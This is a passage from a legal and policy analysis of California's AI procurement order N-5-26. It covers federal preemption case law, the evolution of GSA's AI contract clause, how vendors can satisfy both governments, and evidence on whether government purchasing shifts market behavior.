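| Act of Congress | Yes, within Congress's constitutional powers |

This is why the law firm Morgan Lewis wrote in *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026) that the March framework "does not change the law". In *AI Executive Order Targets State Laws and Seeks Uniform Federal Standards* (2025), Rubin, Gass and colleagues expected the December order to face legal hurdles.

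An act of Congress can preempt state law in three ways. Congress can say so outright. It can regulate a subject so completely that it leaves no room for states to add their own rules. Or the two laws can conflict, either because nobody could obey both or because the state law obstructs Congress's purpose.

But courts generally assume that Congress did not mean to interfere when a state is a market participant, buying or selling as a private company might. A private hospital can refuse to buy software from a company it distrusts, and a state hospital ordinarily can too. Congress can override this assumption because it is only about what Congress intended.

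### Four Supreme Court cases

In *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986), the Supreme Court considered a Wisconsin law that barred state agencies from buying from certain companies for three years. The ban applied to companies that had violated the National Labor Relations Act three times in five years, according to court-enforced orders of the National Labor Relations Board. Wisconsin argued that it was only deciding how to spend its own money. The Court unanimously rejected that argument, holding that the ban was "tantamount to regulation" because its purpose was to deter labor violations. Congress had already chosen the penalties for those violations and given the Board the job of enforcing the law, so Wisconsin could not add its own. Under *Gould*, the question is therefore whether a state is using its purchases to punish conduct that is unrelated to its contracts and that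 federal law reserves for federal control.

The state won *Building and Construction Trades Council v. Associated Builders and Contractors* (1993), usually called *Boston Harbor*. A court had ordered a Massachusetts water authority to clean up the harbor, a ten-year project estimated to cost $6.1 billion. The authority's project manager reached an agreement with the construction unions, which promised not to strike, and the authority required every contractor on the project to accept it. Non-union builders sued under the same labor law. The Court unanimously upheld the requirement because the authority wanted to finish a particular job on time, and a private developer could have made the same bargain. Under the resulting test, courts ask whether a private buyer might impose the condition for business reasons and whether the state has tailored it to the work it is paying for.

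In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down a Massachusetts law that restricted state agencies from buying from companies that did business in Burma, whose military government was abusing human rights. Three months after Massachusetts passed the law, Congress had imposed its own sanctions on Burma and let the president adjust them as conditions changed. The state law applied to companies that Congress had chosen to leave alone, and it weakened the president's bargaining position because he could not lift it. Under *Crosby*, a state purchasing rule can be invalid for obstructing a federal policy even when the two have similar goals.

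California lost the most recent of the four, *Chamber of Commerce v. Brown* (2008). A state law barred employers from using certain state funds to encourage or discourage union organizing. It also made them keep records to prove they had not done so, and exposed them to lawsuits. The state argued that it was only controlling its own money. The Court held, 7–2, that California was regulating, partly because the law's preamble said the state wanted to avoid interfering with workers' choices about unions. The law applied to many employers and had little to do with buying things efficiently. Under *Brown*, courts look at a rule's stated purpose and its breadth.

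### Does "shape market behavior" give the case away?

Newsom's recital that procurement can "shape market behavior" is the kind of statement that hurt California in *Brown*, and the Justice Department could quote it at the start of a complaint. Bloomberg Government's *California AI Order's Procurement Play Is a Regulation Shake-up* (2026) also treats the order as a substitute for regulation that governments have failed to produce. The law firm Pillsbury calls procurement a "lever of influence" that the state is using to shape AI.

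Having a policy goal would hurt California's case, but the state could still win. In *Engine Manufacturers Association v. South Coast Air Quality Management District* (2007), the Ninth Circuit considered rules that told public agencies around Los Angeles to buy cleaner vehicles. The rules were plainly meant to reduce smog, but the court held that a government can pursue a policy goal through its own purchases and still be a market participant. A year later, in *Brown*, the Supreme Court reversed a different Ninth Circuit decision, so California could not rely on the vehicle case alone. But in 2010 the Ninth Circuit again took a fairly generous view, in a case about a community college district's construction projects. It held that a public body can qualify as a market participant by showing either that it is trying to buy efficiently, as a private party would, or that its rule is too narrow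 to be a general policy.

Newsom also wrote that the state must make sure its AI tools protect privacy and civil liberties, which is an ordinary concern for a buyer. The recital introduces a request for advice, and DGS and CDT could still draft certifications that solve a purchasing problem. A court would judge the rule the state eventually adopted.

### How the five directives would fare

The certifications could count as either purchasing decisions or regulation. If the state asks the seller of a benefits chatbot to show that it answers as accurately in Spanish as in English, the request concerns what the state is buying, and *Boston Harbor* supports it. A requirement that the seller stop all its customers worldwide from misusing its models is closer to *Brown*, especially if it applies to every company that wants any state contract. California could reply that private companies also make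 suppliers sign codes of conduct. That reply is stronger if the state can explain how a seller's conduct elsewhere affects the state's own purchase. It could argue, for example, that a developer that ignores abuse by one customer is likely to be careless with another's data.

How California penalizes vendors also matters. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled against the Port of Los Angeles, which had enforced rules for trucking companies by threatening terminal operators with criminal charges. No private port could do that. If a vendor breaks its promises, California would be safer ending the contract than prosecuting. Punishing a knowingly false statement as perjury is probably different, because the crime is lying to the state.

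The exclusion directive most resembles the law in *Gould* because it would shut out companies for past violations that a court had already dealt with, regardless of what they were now offering to sell.

But Wisconsin lost because it added its own penalty for violating a federal labor law that Congress had assigned to the Board. Congress mostly lets states regulate privacy and discrimination alongside the federal government, and the main federal law on job discrimination expressly lets states pass their own. The verdicts against Google and Meta described earlier rest on California law, so excluding those companies would add a state penalty to a violation of state law. A challenger would have to find a federal statute that preempts this. Even the federal law on children's online privacy, which expressly preempts inconsistent state liability, might not be enough, because the Ninth Circuit held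 in *Jones v. Google* (2022) that families can still sue under state laws that forbid the same conduct.

*Gould* may be a bigger problem for rules that California already has. The clause on contempt and the National Labor Relations Board in the state's standard contract form penalizes violations of the same law at issue in *Gould*. The state's ban on companies that break the federal rule on Congolese minerals also adds a state penalty to the federal one. GovOps should be careful about copying either rule.

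The supply-chain directive is less vulnerable to federal override than it looks. In *Crosby*, Massachusetts punished companies that Congress had left alone. Newsom wants state departments to keep buying from companies that the Pentagon has excluded, and neither of the Pentagon's designations of Anthropic forbade such purchases. But the directive could not get around a broader federal ban. In 2024 the Commerce Department used its powers over foreign technology to stop the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States. State departments could not have bought the software even if California's chief information security officer had called that ban improper.

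The federal government has little power over staff training, AskCA and the watermarking guidance because they concern how California runs its own offices. The Supreme Court has repeatedly held that Congress cannot order state officials to carry out federal policy. But preemption could affect watermarking indirectly. If Congress overrode the AI Transparency Act, CDT could still tell departments to label their pictures, but developers would no longer have to build hidden labels into the tools departments use.

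### Which federal statute would a challenger need?

All four Supreme Court cases depended on a particular federal statute, and a preemption challenge to N-5-26 would need one too. The best candidate in existing law may be the FTC Act, because Trump asked the FTC to argue that the act overrides some state AI laws. But the act bans unfair and deceptive practices in general terms and does not mention state purchasing, and state consumer laws have coexisted with it for decades. Asking a company to explain its tests for bias in a certification does not make the company deceive anyone. The FTC's argument would be stronger if California refused to buy a model unless its maker changed accurate answers.

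A new act of Congress would give a challenger a much stronger case, particularly if it expressly covered state contracts. But in *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), a sports betting case, the Supreme Court held that a preemption law must regulate private parties and cannot simply give orders to states. A law giving AI companies a right to sell without meeting certain state conditions would therefore be safer than one forbidding states to impose those conditions.

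### Challenges based on the Constitution

A challenger could argue that a certification violates the Constitution, without relying on a statute. One argument in Trump's order, that states are unlawfully regulating interstate commerce, would be weak here. The market-participant doctrine began in interstate commerce cases, where it protects states that choose their own trading partners. Even state regulations often survive this argument. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states.

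Free speech is a more serious ground, because the First Amendment applies to a state even when it is buying. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a federal rule that required health organizations to declare their opposition to prostitution to receive certain funds. California could ask what safeguards a vendor has, but it could violate the First Amendment if it made the vendor endorse the state's views on bias. The Ninth Circuit's decision in *xAI v. Bonta* may show how far the state can go in requiring companies to disclose facts. Vendors would have a weaker case than xAI, since they can avoid the questions by not bidding.

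The equal-protection argument from Colorado could also come up in California. If the state required a hiring tool to select equal shares of every racial group, the Justice Department could say that the state was making companies discriminate. The department would find it much harder to object if the state asked whether a company measures its tool's error rates.

### One national standard or fifty?

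The administration's best argument for preemption is that "50 different regulatory regimes," as the White House put it in the December order, would be hardest on start-ups, which cannot afford a lawyer for each one. The White House also argued in that order that some states were forcing "ideological bias" into models and that the United States could lose a race with its adversaries. In the March framework, it added that no single state should control AI development because it is "inherently interstate" and affects foreign policy and national security.

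Newsom replies that California leads the industry and can be trusted to set rules for it. N-5-26 lists 33 of the 50 top AI companies as Californian. According to the governor's press release, the San Francisco Bay Area attracted 51% of the AI start-up funding recorded by Carta, which manages start-ups' share ownership, in the year to mid-2025. These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because California's laws on training data and AI labels took effect only in 2026. The laws also apply to companies elsewhere that offer their products in California, so counting headquarters doesn't measure the laws' cost.

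California's better reply is to point to Congress's own record, as Newsom's office did when it wrote that Republicans there had failed to pass "even the most basic protections" on AI. Preempting state laws before a federal standard exists would leave people with fewer protections for an unknown length of time. The recent bills at least offer federal duties in exchange, but a three-year ban on state laws would be a poor trade if those duties were weak.

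The case for a single standard is strongest for rules about how companies build models, since a developer can't easily train a different one for each state. It is weaker for purchasing, because every large customer has its own terms, and Morgan Lewis points out that the federal government also uses procurement to influence AI companies. A start-up that dislikes California's certification can avoid it by selling to someone else, but a law that covers everyone would apply whoever the customer was. Fifty different state forms would still be a nuisance for a small firm, though the states could solve much of that problem by agreeing on one.

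## Can one vendor satisfy both California and the federal government?

For now it can, because only the federal government has finished writing its new terms. The General Services Administration (GSA), the federal counterpart of California's DGS, issued its AI contract clause at the end of September 2026. California is not known to have developed its certifications beyond the outline in N-5-26. A company that sells the same model to both governments has to guess what DGS and CDT will ask, and whether an answer that satisfies California would cause problems with the federal government.

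### How the federal terms developed

In July 2025 Trump signed an order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires agencies to buy only models that follow two "unbiased AI principles", truthfulness and ideological neutrality. That December the White House's Office of Management and Budget told agencies to revise their purchasing policies and set documentation and disclosure duties for AI contractors, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

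GSA published its first draft of a contract clause on March 6, 2026, three days after Hegseth signed the determination against Anthropic. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) connects the two events. The draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have given the government a license to use a contractor's AI for "any lawful Government purpose". It would also have barred the AI from refusing a task because of the company's "discretionary policies", but would not have required the company to retrain its model. A developer would apparently have had to switch off a filter it had added, but could have kept any refusals the model had learned in training.

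Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told MeriTalk that the draft would make AI less safe by requiring responses "regardless of the risks". Contractors objected to the draft's scope, its ban on foreign AI, its open-ended license and the informal way GSA had introduced it. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) attribute the rewriting to these objections in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*. GSA published a second draft on June 17 and the final clause on September 28.

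| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | AI must be a "neutral, nonpartisan tool"; diversity, equity and inclusion named as a "dogma" | The principles stay, but without that example | "Reasonable efforts" at accuracy and objectivity; the list of principles is gone |
| Lawful use | Any lawful government purpose, and no refusals based on company policy | Only the work in the contract; no-refusal rule removed | GSA is not known to have restored the no-refusal rule |
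| Data | The government owns what goes in and comes out, and nobody may train other models on it | The same, with protection for the contractor's own material | Also defines and protects records that reveal how the government works |
| Disclosure | Every AI system used, and whether the company adapted it to non-federal rules | Contractors may withhold source code, model weights and trade secrets | Documents and testing methods on request |
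| Foreign AI | Banned | Contractors must "maximize" their use of American models | Limits on foreign control, with exceptions for open-source parts and fully open models |

Complaints continued after the June draft, and GSA received more than 75 comments from companies and others by the August deadline. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that the chipmaker Nvidia objected on behalf of developers who publish models for anyone to download. These developers may never see government data or deal with the government, so they could not accept its contract terms. Palantir, which sells software that runs other companies' models, objected that it could not answer for models it does not control, and asked GSA to withdraw the clause. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a group of federal contractors, wrote that such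 firms "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality". The Association for Competitive Technology (2026) asked GSA to keep the neutrality principles from covering ordinary, good-faith choices about training data.

GSA accepted much of this. It now applies the clause to subcontractors only if they handle government data, and it asks the main contractor to make "best efforts" to vet them. GSA issued the clause as a "class deviation", a departure from its own regulation that works as policy until GSA withdraws it or writes a formal rule. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the clause took effect on October 19 and that contracting officers may also add it to existing contracts.

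### What the final clause requires

The clause covers purchases of chatbots, AI agents, document tools and other products in which a large language model (LLM) is a material feature and handles government data. It doesn't apply to a contractor's internal use of AI, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). The clause also wouldn't cover a hiring tool that scores applicants with an ordinary statistical formula, though California's bias certification might well.

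A contractor must use reasonable efforts to make the LLM answer factual questions accurately and admit uncertainty when the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. The contractor must tell the government within seven days about a change that materially increases bias, weakens safety guardrails or makes the output less truthful, and must report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours. If the government ends an order because of the contractor's failure, the contractor may have to pay the cost of removing the system, up to 25% of the order's value.

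Part of the neutrality requirement remains. The government can still run automated tests for "unsolicited ideological content" and ask for documents tied to the "unbiased AI principles", although GSA deleted the list that explained those principles. A contractor would presumably have to find them in Trump's July order, which still binds the agencies. The government can also suspend a model "at any time", whereas under the June draft a suspension would have lasted until the contractor fixed the problem.

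Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, greeted the cuts with "Hallelujah" and calls the original requirement technically and contractually unworkable (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*). Corynne McSherry of the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation supports testing models for bias but worries that officials could label any content they dislike "ideological". Anex-Ries thinks the final text still leaves some room for political pressure, though less than the drafts did. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, which represents technology companies, sees many improvements but also several remaining obstacles to selling to the government.

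### The two sets of terms side by side

The first four rows of the table cover the three subjects of California's proposed certifications, with civil rights split across two rows. The last two rows cover federal terms that have no counterpart in those certifications.

| Subject | Federal terms | California | Can one vendor meet both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal content | Notice within seven days if guardrails weaken | Explain safeguards against child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images | Compatible |
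| Harmful bias | Accurate, objective answers; tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content" | Explain safeguards against models that display harmful bias or lack governance to reduce it | Compatible if the vendor corrects errors; otherwise unknown until California defines harmful bias |
| Unlawful surveillance, detention and discrimination | The clause overrides conflicting company terms; the Pentagon has demanded "all lawful uses" | Explain safeguards against these violations | Compatible for bans on unlawful uses; the buyers pull apart if a vendor also bans lawful ones |
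| Free speech, voting and "human autonomy" | No direct equivalent, apart from the tests for ideological content | Explain safeguards | Unknown until California's wording exists |
| Government data | Strict limits on who may handle it and why | Existing state rules also restrict the use of state data | Compatible |
| Foreign AI | Limits on foreign control | No rule in the order | Compatible, since the vendor can follow the federal rule everywhere |

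Cleary Gottlieb also considers the two governments substantially aligned on illegal content. The law firm expects the clash to be over bias, because Trump's December 2025 order criticized Colorado's discrimination law for possibly forcing models to "produce false results". But it considers a direct conflict less likely because Newsom wrote about governance and safeguards and did not demand particular outputs.

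### Fixing a hiring tool

Suppose a company sells both governments an LLM that reads job applications and reports who meets the minimum requirements. The company tests it on the résumés of 1,000 women and 1,000 men, all of whom human reviewers judged qualified. The tool wrongly rejects 120 women and 60 men. The engineers discover that it treats anyone with a career break as lacking experience, even if their earlier jobs add up to the required years. After they correct this, it wrongly rejects 55 women and 50 men.

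Both buyers should be pleased. The gap between women and men has fallen from six percentage points to half a point, which is good evidence for a bias certification. The correction also cut total errors from 180 to 105, so a federal official who objected to it would be favoring a less accurate tool.

The company would have a problem if it tried to equalize pass rates for women and men. Suppose another job requires an engineering license, which 300 of 1,000 female applicants and 400 of 1,000 male applicants hold. An accurate tool passes 30% of the women and 40% of the men. To pass 40% of both, it would have to report that 100 unlicensed women have a license. Doing this on purpose would clearly conflict with the federal accuracy requirement.

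California probably could not legally ask for this, and would be unwise to try. The federal Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust employment test scores by race or sex, and California's constitution forbids racial or sex preferences in public employment. If the license isn't necessary for the job, the department can drop the requirement, and the tool can still report truthfully who has one. DGS and CDT could avoid most of the conflict by defining harmful bias as unequal error rates and leaving the choice of job requirements to the employer.

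Some corrections help one group but hurt another. A benefits chatbot might answer 95% of questions correctly in English and 80% in Spanish. After retraining, it gets 90% right in English and 89% in Spanish. California might well consider this an improvement, particularly for an office with many Spanish-speaking claimants. But a federal agency that uses the chatbot only in English would have a worse product, and the company might have to report the change within seven days. Reporting it is not an admission of a violation, but the agency could suspend the chatbot.

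A tool that scores a quality with no agreed right answer, such as "leadership potential", is the hardest to correct. If women score lower, the company can't show that changing their scores made the tool more accurate. California may therefore suspect bias if the company leaves the scores alone, and a federal tester may suspect ideology if the company raises them. The company could try to show that the scores predict job performance. If it can't, it should probably stop selling those scores to either government.

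### Changing what a model says

Trump's July order was aimed mostly at a different kind of adjustment, which is training a model to give one political side's answers to contested questions. Examples include whether affirmative action is fair, which is a question about values, and how much of the pay gap between men and women comes from discrimination, which is partly about evidence that researchers interpret differently. Nothing in California's outline clearly requires such training, and its reference to free speech could even count against it.

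If a user asks an image generator for a picture of a nurse and it always draws a woman, the developer can make it draw men too without misleading anyone. But if the user asks for the men who signed the Declaration of Independence and the model includes women to make the group more diverse, the picture is false. In his order, Trump complained about a model that had changed the race or sex of historical figures.

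The word "unsolicited" in GSA's clause should protect many answers, such as an explanation of the arguments for affirmative action given to someone who asked for it. It would not protect a lecture on diversity added to a requested spreadsheet. But McSherry is right that the clause leaves "ideological" undefined. An official could apply it to a well-supported statement about climate change or vaccines, and a company that wanted to keep its contract might weaken the answer. The March draft would have let the government keep its tests secret. In June GSA added a requirement that the government disclose enough for the contractor to understand a finding of non-compliance. This would make a politically motivated finding easier to challenge, but it is unclear whether the final clause kept the requirement.

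### Can a vendor forbid surveillance?

California's outline concerns unlawful surveillance, so a company that forbids only unlawful uses could give both governments the same answer. They would learn little from it, because those uses are already illegal. The two governments differ over a company that also forbids some lawful uses, as Anthropic did.

Suppose a developer's terms forbid customers from using its model to track people's movements, even where the law allows it. DGS and CDT would probably see this as a strong safeguard. A federal agency that only wants to summarize public comments might not care. An immigration or police agency that wants to analyze location data it has lawfully bought would have to choose another model or persuade the developer to change its terms.

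GSA's March draft would have settled that argument in the agency's favor by forbidding refusals based on company policy. The June draft removed that rule and limited the government's license to the purpose and scope of each contract, according to Wiley's *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026). If the final clause keeps that limit, the dispute would depend on how the contract describes the work. A developer that agreed to help analyze location data would have little basis for citing its terms of service later, because the clause overrides conflicting company terms. It would do better to raise the restriction before signing, or not to bid.

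The Pentagon has its own demands, and a company that refuses them can lose much more than one sale. The D.C. Circuit's ruling against Anthropic allows the Pentagon to treat a company's publicly stated limit as a supply-chain risk. A company that wants military work may decide that a strict surveillance policy is too risky, even if California would reward it.

### Separate versions for separate buyers

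A company could sell both governments the same underlying model with different filters, instructions and terms of use. This is fairly cheap. Anthropic already had separate terms for the military before its dispute with the Pentagon. Training a second model would cost far more and double the testing. Most bias corrections in the hiring example should not need a second version, because both governments benefit from fewer mistakes.

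Separate versions would work better for the federal government than for California. GSA's March draft provided for tests of the AI "as deployed and configured for government users", so a version made for federal agencies could pass regardless of what the company sold elsewhere. If California's certifications cover a company's conduct toward all its customers, a developer that dropped its ban on tracking people from a federal agency's version might have to explain that to California. The Californian version would still have the ban, but the company could no longer say that it prevents anyone from using its technology this way.

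The March draft's disclosure rule would have required a contractor to report, within 30 days of winning a contract, whether it had modified its AI to comply with a framework other than the federal government's. That wording could easily have covered a California certification. It is unclear whether GSA kept the rule, but a company should assume that each government may read what the company tells the other.

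Cleary Gottlieb advises companies to check that their bias policies satisfy California while minimizing the risk of federal scrutiny. The safest way is to describe the tests by reporting how often the tool was wrong for each group, what caused the errors and what the company changed. A company could give the same description to both governments. It would be much riskier to promise California "equitable outcomes" and promise the federal government that the model takes no account of group differences, because at least one of those promises might be false.

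A small firm like the twelve-person maker of the permit assistant has less choice, because it can't retrain the model or decide which versions the developer sells. GSA's clause at least offers a way to divide the responsibility, by having the main contractor gather attestations from subcontractors that handle government data and document how it vetted them. Nvidia had argued for this approach, writing that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". If DGS and CDT accepted the same attestations where the questions overlap, the firm would have to ask the developer only for answers the attestations don't cover.

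## Does state purchasing power change what AI companies do?

Newsom based N-5-26 on the idea that public procurement can "shape market behavior". Procurement probably gives California little influence over the largest AI developers, because the state buys too little from them to justify expensive changes. It has more influence over smaller software firms, and over changes that cost a developer little. No AI company is known to have changed a model or a policy because of the order, but none has had to, since no certification is known to be in force.

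### How a buyer's rules could spread

Suppose California bought only chatbots whose makers had tested them in five languages. A developer that wanted the contract would run the tests and fix the errors it found. It sells the same model to everyone, so a bank in Ohio would get the better chatbot too. Other states and companies, which may not have the staff to write their own requirements, might then copy California's.

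State purchasing can change what AI companies do only if the state spends enough that suppliers would rather comply than leave. Making a separate version for the state also has to cost more than changing the product for everyone. Finally, the state needs a way to check compliance, or suppliers can claim to comply without changing anything.

AI only partly meets the second condition. Developers rarely train a separate model for one customer, so screening abusive images out of the training data would benefit everyone. But a developer could ban the tracking of individuals in its California contract and allow it in all the others.

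Governments can already adopt each other's terms through cooperative purchasing, in which one state runs the competition and negotiates a contract that other states and cities can use. California could put its AI certification into such a contract. But a vague certification would spread just as easily, and the Federation of American Scientists warns that these agreements can lock many jurisdictions into the same terms.

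Some companies may also change their practices before any rule exists. Morgan Lewis called the order "a clear signal" that California will expect contractors to have robust AI compliance programs. A firm already planning to write a bias policy might write it with the order's three subjects in mind, but outsiders would find that effect almost impossible to detect.

### How much does California buy?

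The order concerns state contracts, which are a tiny part of California's economy. A company that refused to sign a certification could still sell to every business and household in the state. Cat Casey, who advises law firms on AI, made a broader claim in an April commentary published by Bloomberg Government, writing that the standards would control AI companies' access to the world's fourth largest economy, "a market that they can't afford to walk away from".

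State departments awarded $12.21 billion in contracts in the year to June 2025, according to the California Department of General Services' *Consolidated Annual Report*. Information technology accounted for $3.05 billion of the total, up 14% from the year before. All the departments' contracts together equal roughly 0.3% of California's annual economic output of about $4.1 trillion. Universities and other independent bodies reported a further $2.83 billion in contracts of all kinds, but they don't have to report and N-5-26 may not apply to them.

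California does not publish a total for AI alone. Its $3.05 billion technology budget also covers laptops, networks and consultants, so it is a generous upper limit on AI spending. Microsoft reported revenue of $281.7 billion for the same 12 months. If the state had spent its whole technology budget with Microsoft, that would have been about 1% of the company's revenue.

Companies that mainly sell AI are smaller, but California would still be a minor customer. If the state bought accounts for 250,000 employees from one developer at $20 a month each, it would spend $60 million a year. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in January 2026 that the company's annualized revenue had passed $20 billion in 2025, and $60 million is 0.3% of that. The state's spending is also unlikely to jump soon, because its 2026–27 budget mostly continues existing technology projects, according to StateScoop.

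The federal government spent $812 billion on contracts in fiscal 2025, according to GSA, about 66 times as much as California's departments. Much of that went to things like aircraft and weapons, but a company that had to choose between the two governments' terms would still have a commercial reason to prefer the federal ones.

California can influence an AI company even if it provides a small share of the company's revenue, because the company compares the cost of meeting a condition with what the contract is worth. If the $60 million contract brought in $15 million of profit, the developer would spend $1 million a year on extra bias tests to keep it, but it would not give up $500 million in sales to customers who use its model for lawful surveillance. The state can hope for better testing, clearer documents and a named person to call when something goes wrong, but it can't expect a developer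 to abandon a profitable line of business.

State contracts matter more to firms that specialize in government software. The Federation of American Scientists found a median value of about $1 million in a collection of more than 600 state AI contracts. That amount is trivial to Microsoft, but a twelve-person permit-software firm might close without it. Small businesses received 28% of California's technology spending in 2024–25, or about $860 million. Many of these firms build on models that larger companies own, so California has the most power over the companies with the least control over the underlying models.

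### What happened with green buildings

The best evidence for the order's premise comes from a study of construction in California. *Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (Simcoe and Toffel, 2014) examines whether private developers built greener when a city required green construction only for its own buildings. It measures this by counting the private buildings that developers registered for LEED, a rating system run by the nonprofit US Green Building Council.

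Their data covered 735 California cities and towns from 2001 to 2008. Cities that adopt green rules tend to be larger, richer and more environmentally minded, so simply comparing them with other cities would have been misleading. The researchers matched 26 adopting cities with 180 others of similar size and with a similar share of Toyota Priuses, a hybrid car they used as a sign of green tastes. The matched groups were also similar in income, education and solar installations.

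Each year under a green purchasing policy was associated with about 2.1 more private LEED registrations in a city, which is large compared with the average of 7.4 over the whole eight years. Registrations also rose by about 12% in neighboring cities without such a policy. The number of architects, contractors and other professionals with LEED training rose too.

The increase in trained professionals suggests how the policies worked. Developers did not want to plan green buildings until they could find people who knew the standard, and architects did not want to study for the exam until developers wanted green buildings. City projects gave architects guaranteed work, so they no longer had to wait for developers. Simcoe and Toffel found no sign that the policies worked better in greener cities, which suggests that raising awareness of LEED was not their main effect.

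The evidence is weaker when the researchers follow the same cities over time. Registrations grew faster after a city adopted its policy, but the change was statistically significant only in neighboring cities, perhaps because that sample was larger, with 80 cities. Matching also can't rule out unmeasured causes, such as an energetic local builders' association. Registering a building shows only that the developer intends to seek a rating. Studies disagree about how much LEED buildings save in running costs.

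Even if the result is right, it may not carry over to AI. Simcoe and Toffel advise caution where the government's share of purchases is small, where suppliers gain little from complying, or where standards are already mature.

| Condition | Green buildings in California | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Government's share of the market | Large: 26% of US spending on maintenance and repair construction | Small for the biggest developers |
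| Benefit to the supplier | Rents 3–5% higher | Uncertain: fewer errors may attract customers, but few customers can see the tests |
| State of the standard | LEED was new and becoming dominant | No agreed test for harmful bias |
| Who checks | An outside body approves the application | The company attests for itself |

The third row is the most encouraging for California. AI developers and outside testers may be waiting for each other, as building developers and architects were. An AI developer has little reason to pay for an independent bias test that no customer asks for, and few people will train as testers without paying clients. If DGS and CDT required such tests for high-risk tools, the state could create the first steady demand for them. A certification that companies write themselves would not create that demand, because it requires no outside tester.

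A fixed standard can also backfire. Simcoe and Toffel point out that suppliers may cluster just above the minimum a purchasing rule sets, including some that would otherwise have done better. A company now testing its model in 20 languages might cut back to five if California required only five.

### When purchasing rules did little

The federal government tried to steer computer networking in much the same way. In 1990 it began requiring agencies to specify a set of international protocols called OSI when they bought network equipment. Manufacturers added OSI products to their catalogs, but most customers, including many of the agencies, kept using TCP/IP, the protocols that run the internet, because it already worked and was cheaper. The government dropped the requirement in 1995. It was a far bigger customer for networks than California is for AI.

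In a more recent dispute, the Pentagon threatened Anthropic with severe penalties but could not get the company to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic did give up most of its other restrictions, so a company will apparently make concessions to a large customer on points it cares less about. California would be asking for more safeguards rather than fewer, which some developers may welcome, but it has much less money to offer than the Pentagon.

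Suppliers can also change the buyer's terms, as they did with GSA's AI clause. California will probably have to compromise too, since the federal government did.

Sometimes a purchasing policy doesn't control what the government buys. California aims to award 25% of its contract dollars to small businesses. It exceeded that goal in 2024–25 but missed it in four of the past ten years, falling to 14.6% in 2020–21, according to the California Department of General Services. The departments that missed it last year had practical reasons. The state hospitals, for example, must buy drugs through a statewide program that offers no small suppliers. A department that has built its call center around one AI model would have an equally good reason to ask for an exception. The comparison is rough, because the small-business figure is a statewide goal, not a condition of each contract.

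California has also left much of its existing power unused. The Federation of American Scientists analyzed AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah and found that 77% of the provisions were boilerplate. Only 5.3% dealt with transparency and 2.4% with fairness and accountability. Many of the California contracts presumably predate the GenAI terms that DGS introduced in February 2025, so newer ones may be better. But some state AI contracts last a decade or more, so a certification that applies only to new business would take years to reach all the state's suppliers.

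### Was the order the first of its kind?

States were making rules for buying AI before N-5-26, so the California Governor's Office was wrong if it meant such rules when its press release called the order "first-of-its-kind". Connecticut passed a law in June 2023 that told its budget office to write policies on how agencies buy and use AI, including safeguards against unlawful discrimination. Washington's governor ordered guidelines on buying generative AI in January 2024. The Federation of American Scientists recommends Colorado's and San José's systems for reviewing AI purchases by risk as models for other states. Newsom's own 2023 order also came before N-5-26.

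Parts of N-5-26 seem new. The review of federal supply-chain designations almost certainly is, since the Pentagon had never designated an American company until a month before the order. Expecting vendors to explain how they stop all their customers from misusing their technology, and not just how their products will serve the state, also goes further than most purchasing rules. But DGS and CDT have not yet turned that expectation into anything a vendor can sign.

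No other state is known to have copied the order, though Casey had written that "soon it may be 50 states with 50 procurement standards". Governors have since acted on other AI issues. Teale (2026) reported in *Governors take major actions on AI* that when Newsom signed another AI order in September, Virginia's governor, Abigail Spanberger, was tightening standards for data centers. Other states may be waiting to see what California's certifications look like, and there is no form for them to copy yet.

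### Purchasing or regulation?

California also regulates AI developers directly. SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to publish their safety frameworks, submit risk assessments and report critical safety incidents (DLA Piper, 2026). The law applies to these developers whether or not they sell anything to the state.

| | Purchasing rule | Law on AI developers |
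|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Companies that want state business | Every company the law describes |
| Models the company hasn't released | Mostly out of reach, since the state isn't buying them | The law can cover training and internal use |
| What the state can do about a violation | Reject the bid, end the contract or sue over a false statement | Impose fines or, if the law allows it, order the company to stop |
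| Fit with a particular use | Good: a department can test the chatbot it is buying | Poor: the rules have to suit every customer |
| How the state adopts it | Agencies can add many terms themselves | The Legislature must pass a bill |

The last row explains much of the appeal of purchasing. The Federation of American Scientists describes contract language as a "relatively low friction" tool that needs no new AI legislation. Budget subcommittee staff made a similar point in the California State Assembly's *Agenda* (2026) for an April hearing. They noted that N-5-26 lacks the force of law but called its use of purchasing power "a notable counterweight" to federal efforts to limit state AI policy.

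Less than six months after signing N-5-26, Newsom turned to direct regulation. On September 9 he signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent verification organizations, private bodies that assess AI systems for risk, and AB 1405, which sets up a state registry of AI auditors and standards for their independence. Nine days later, in Executive Order N-9-26, he asked GovOps for advice on making large developers host verifiers in their labs and on requiring a "kill switch" for the most advanced models. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, noted that these proposals revived parts of a bill Newsom had vetoed in 2024.

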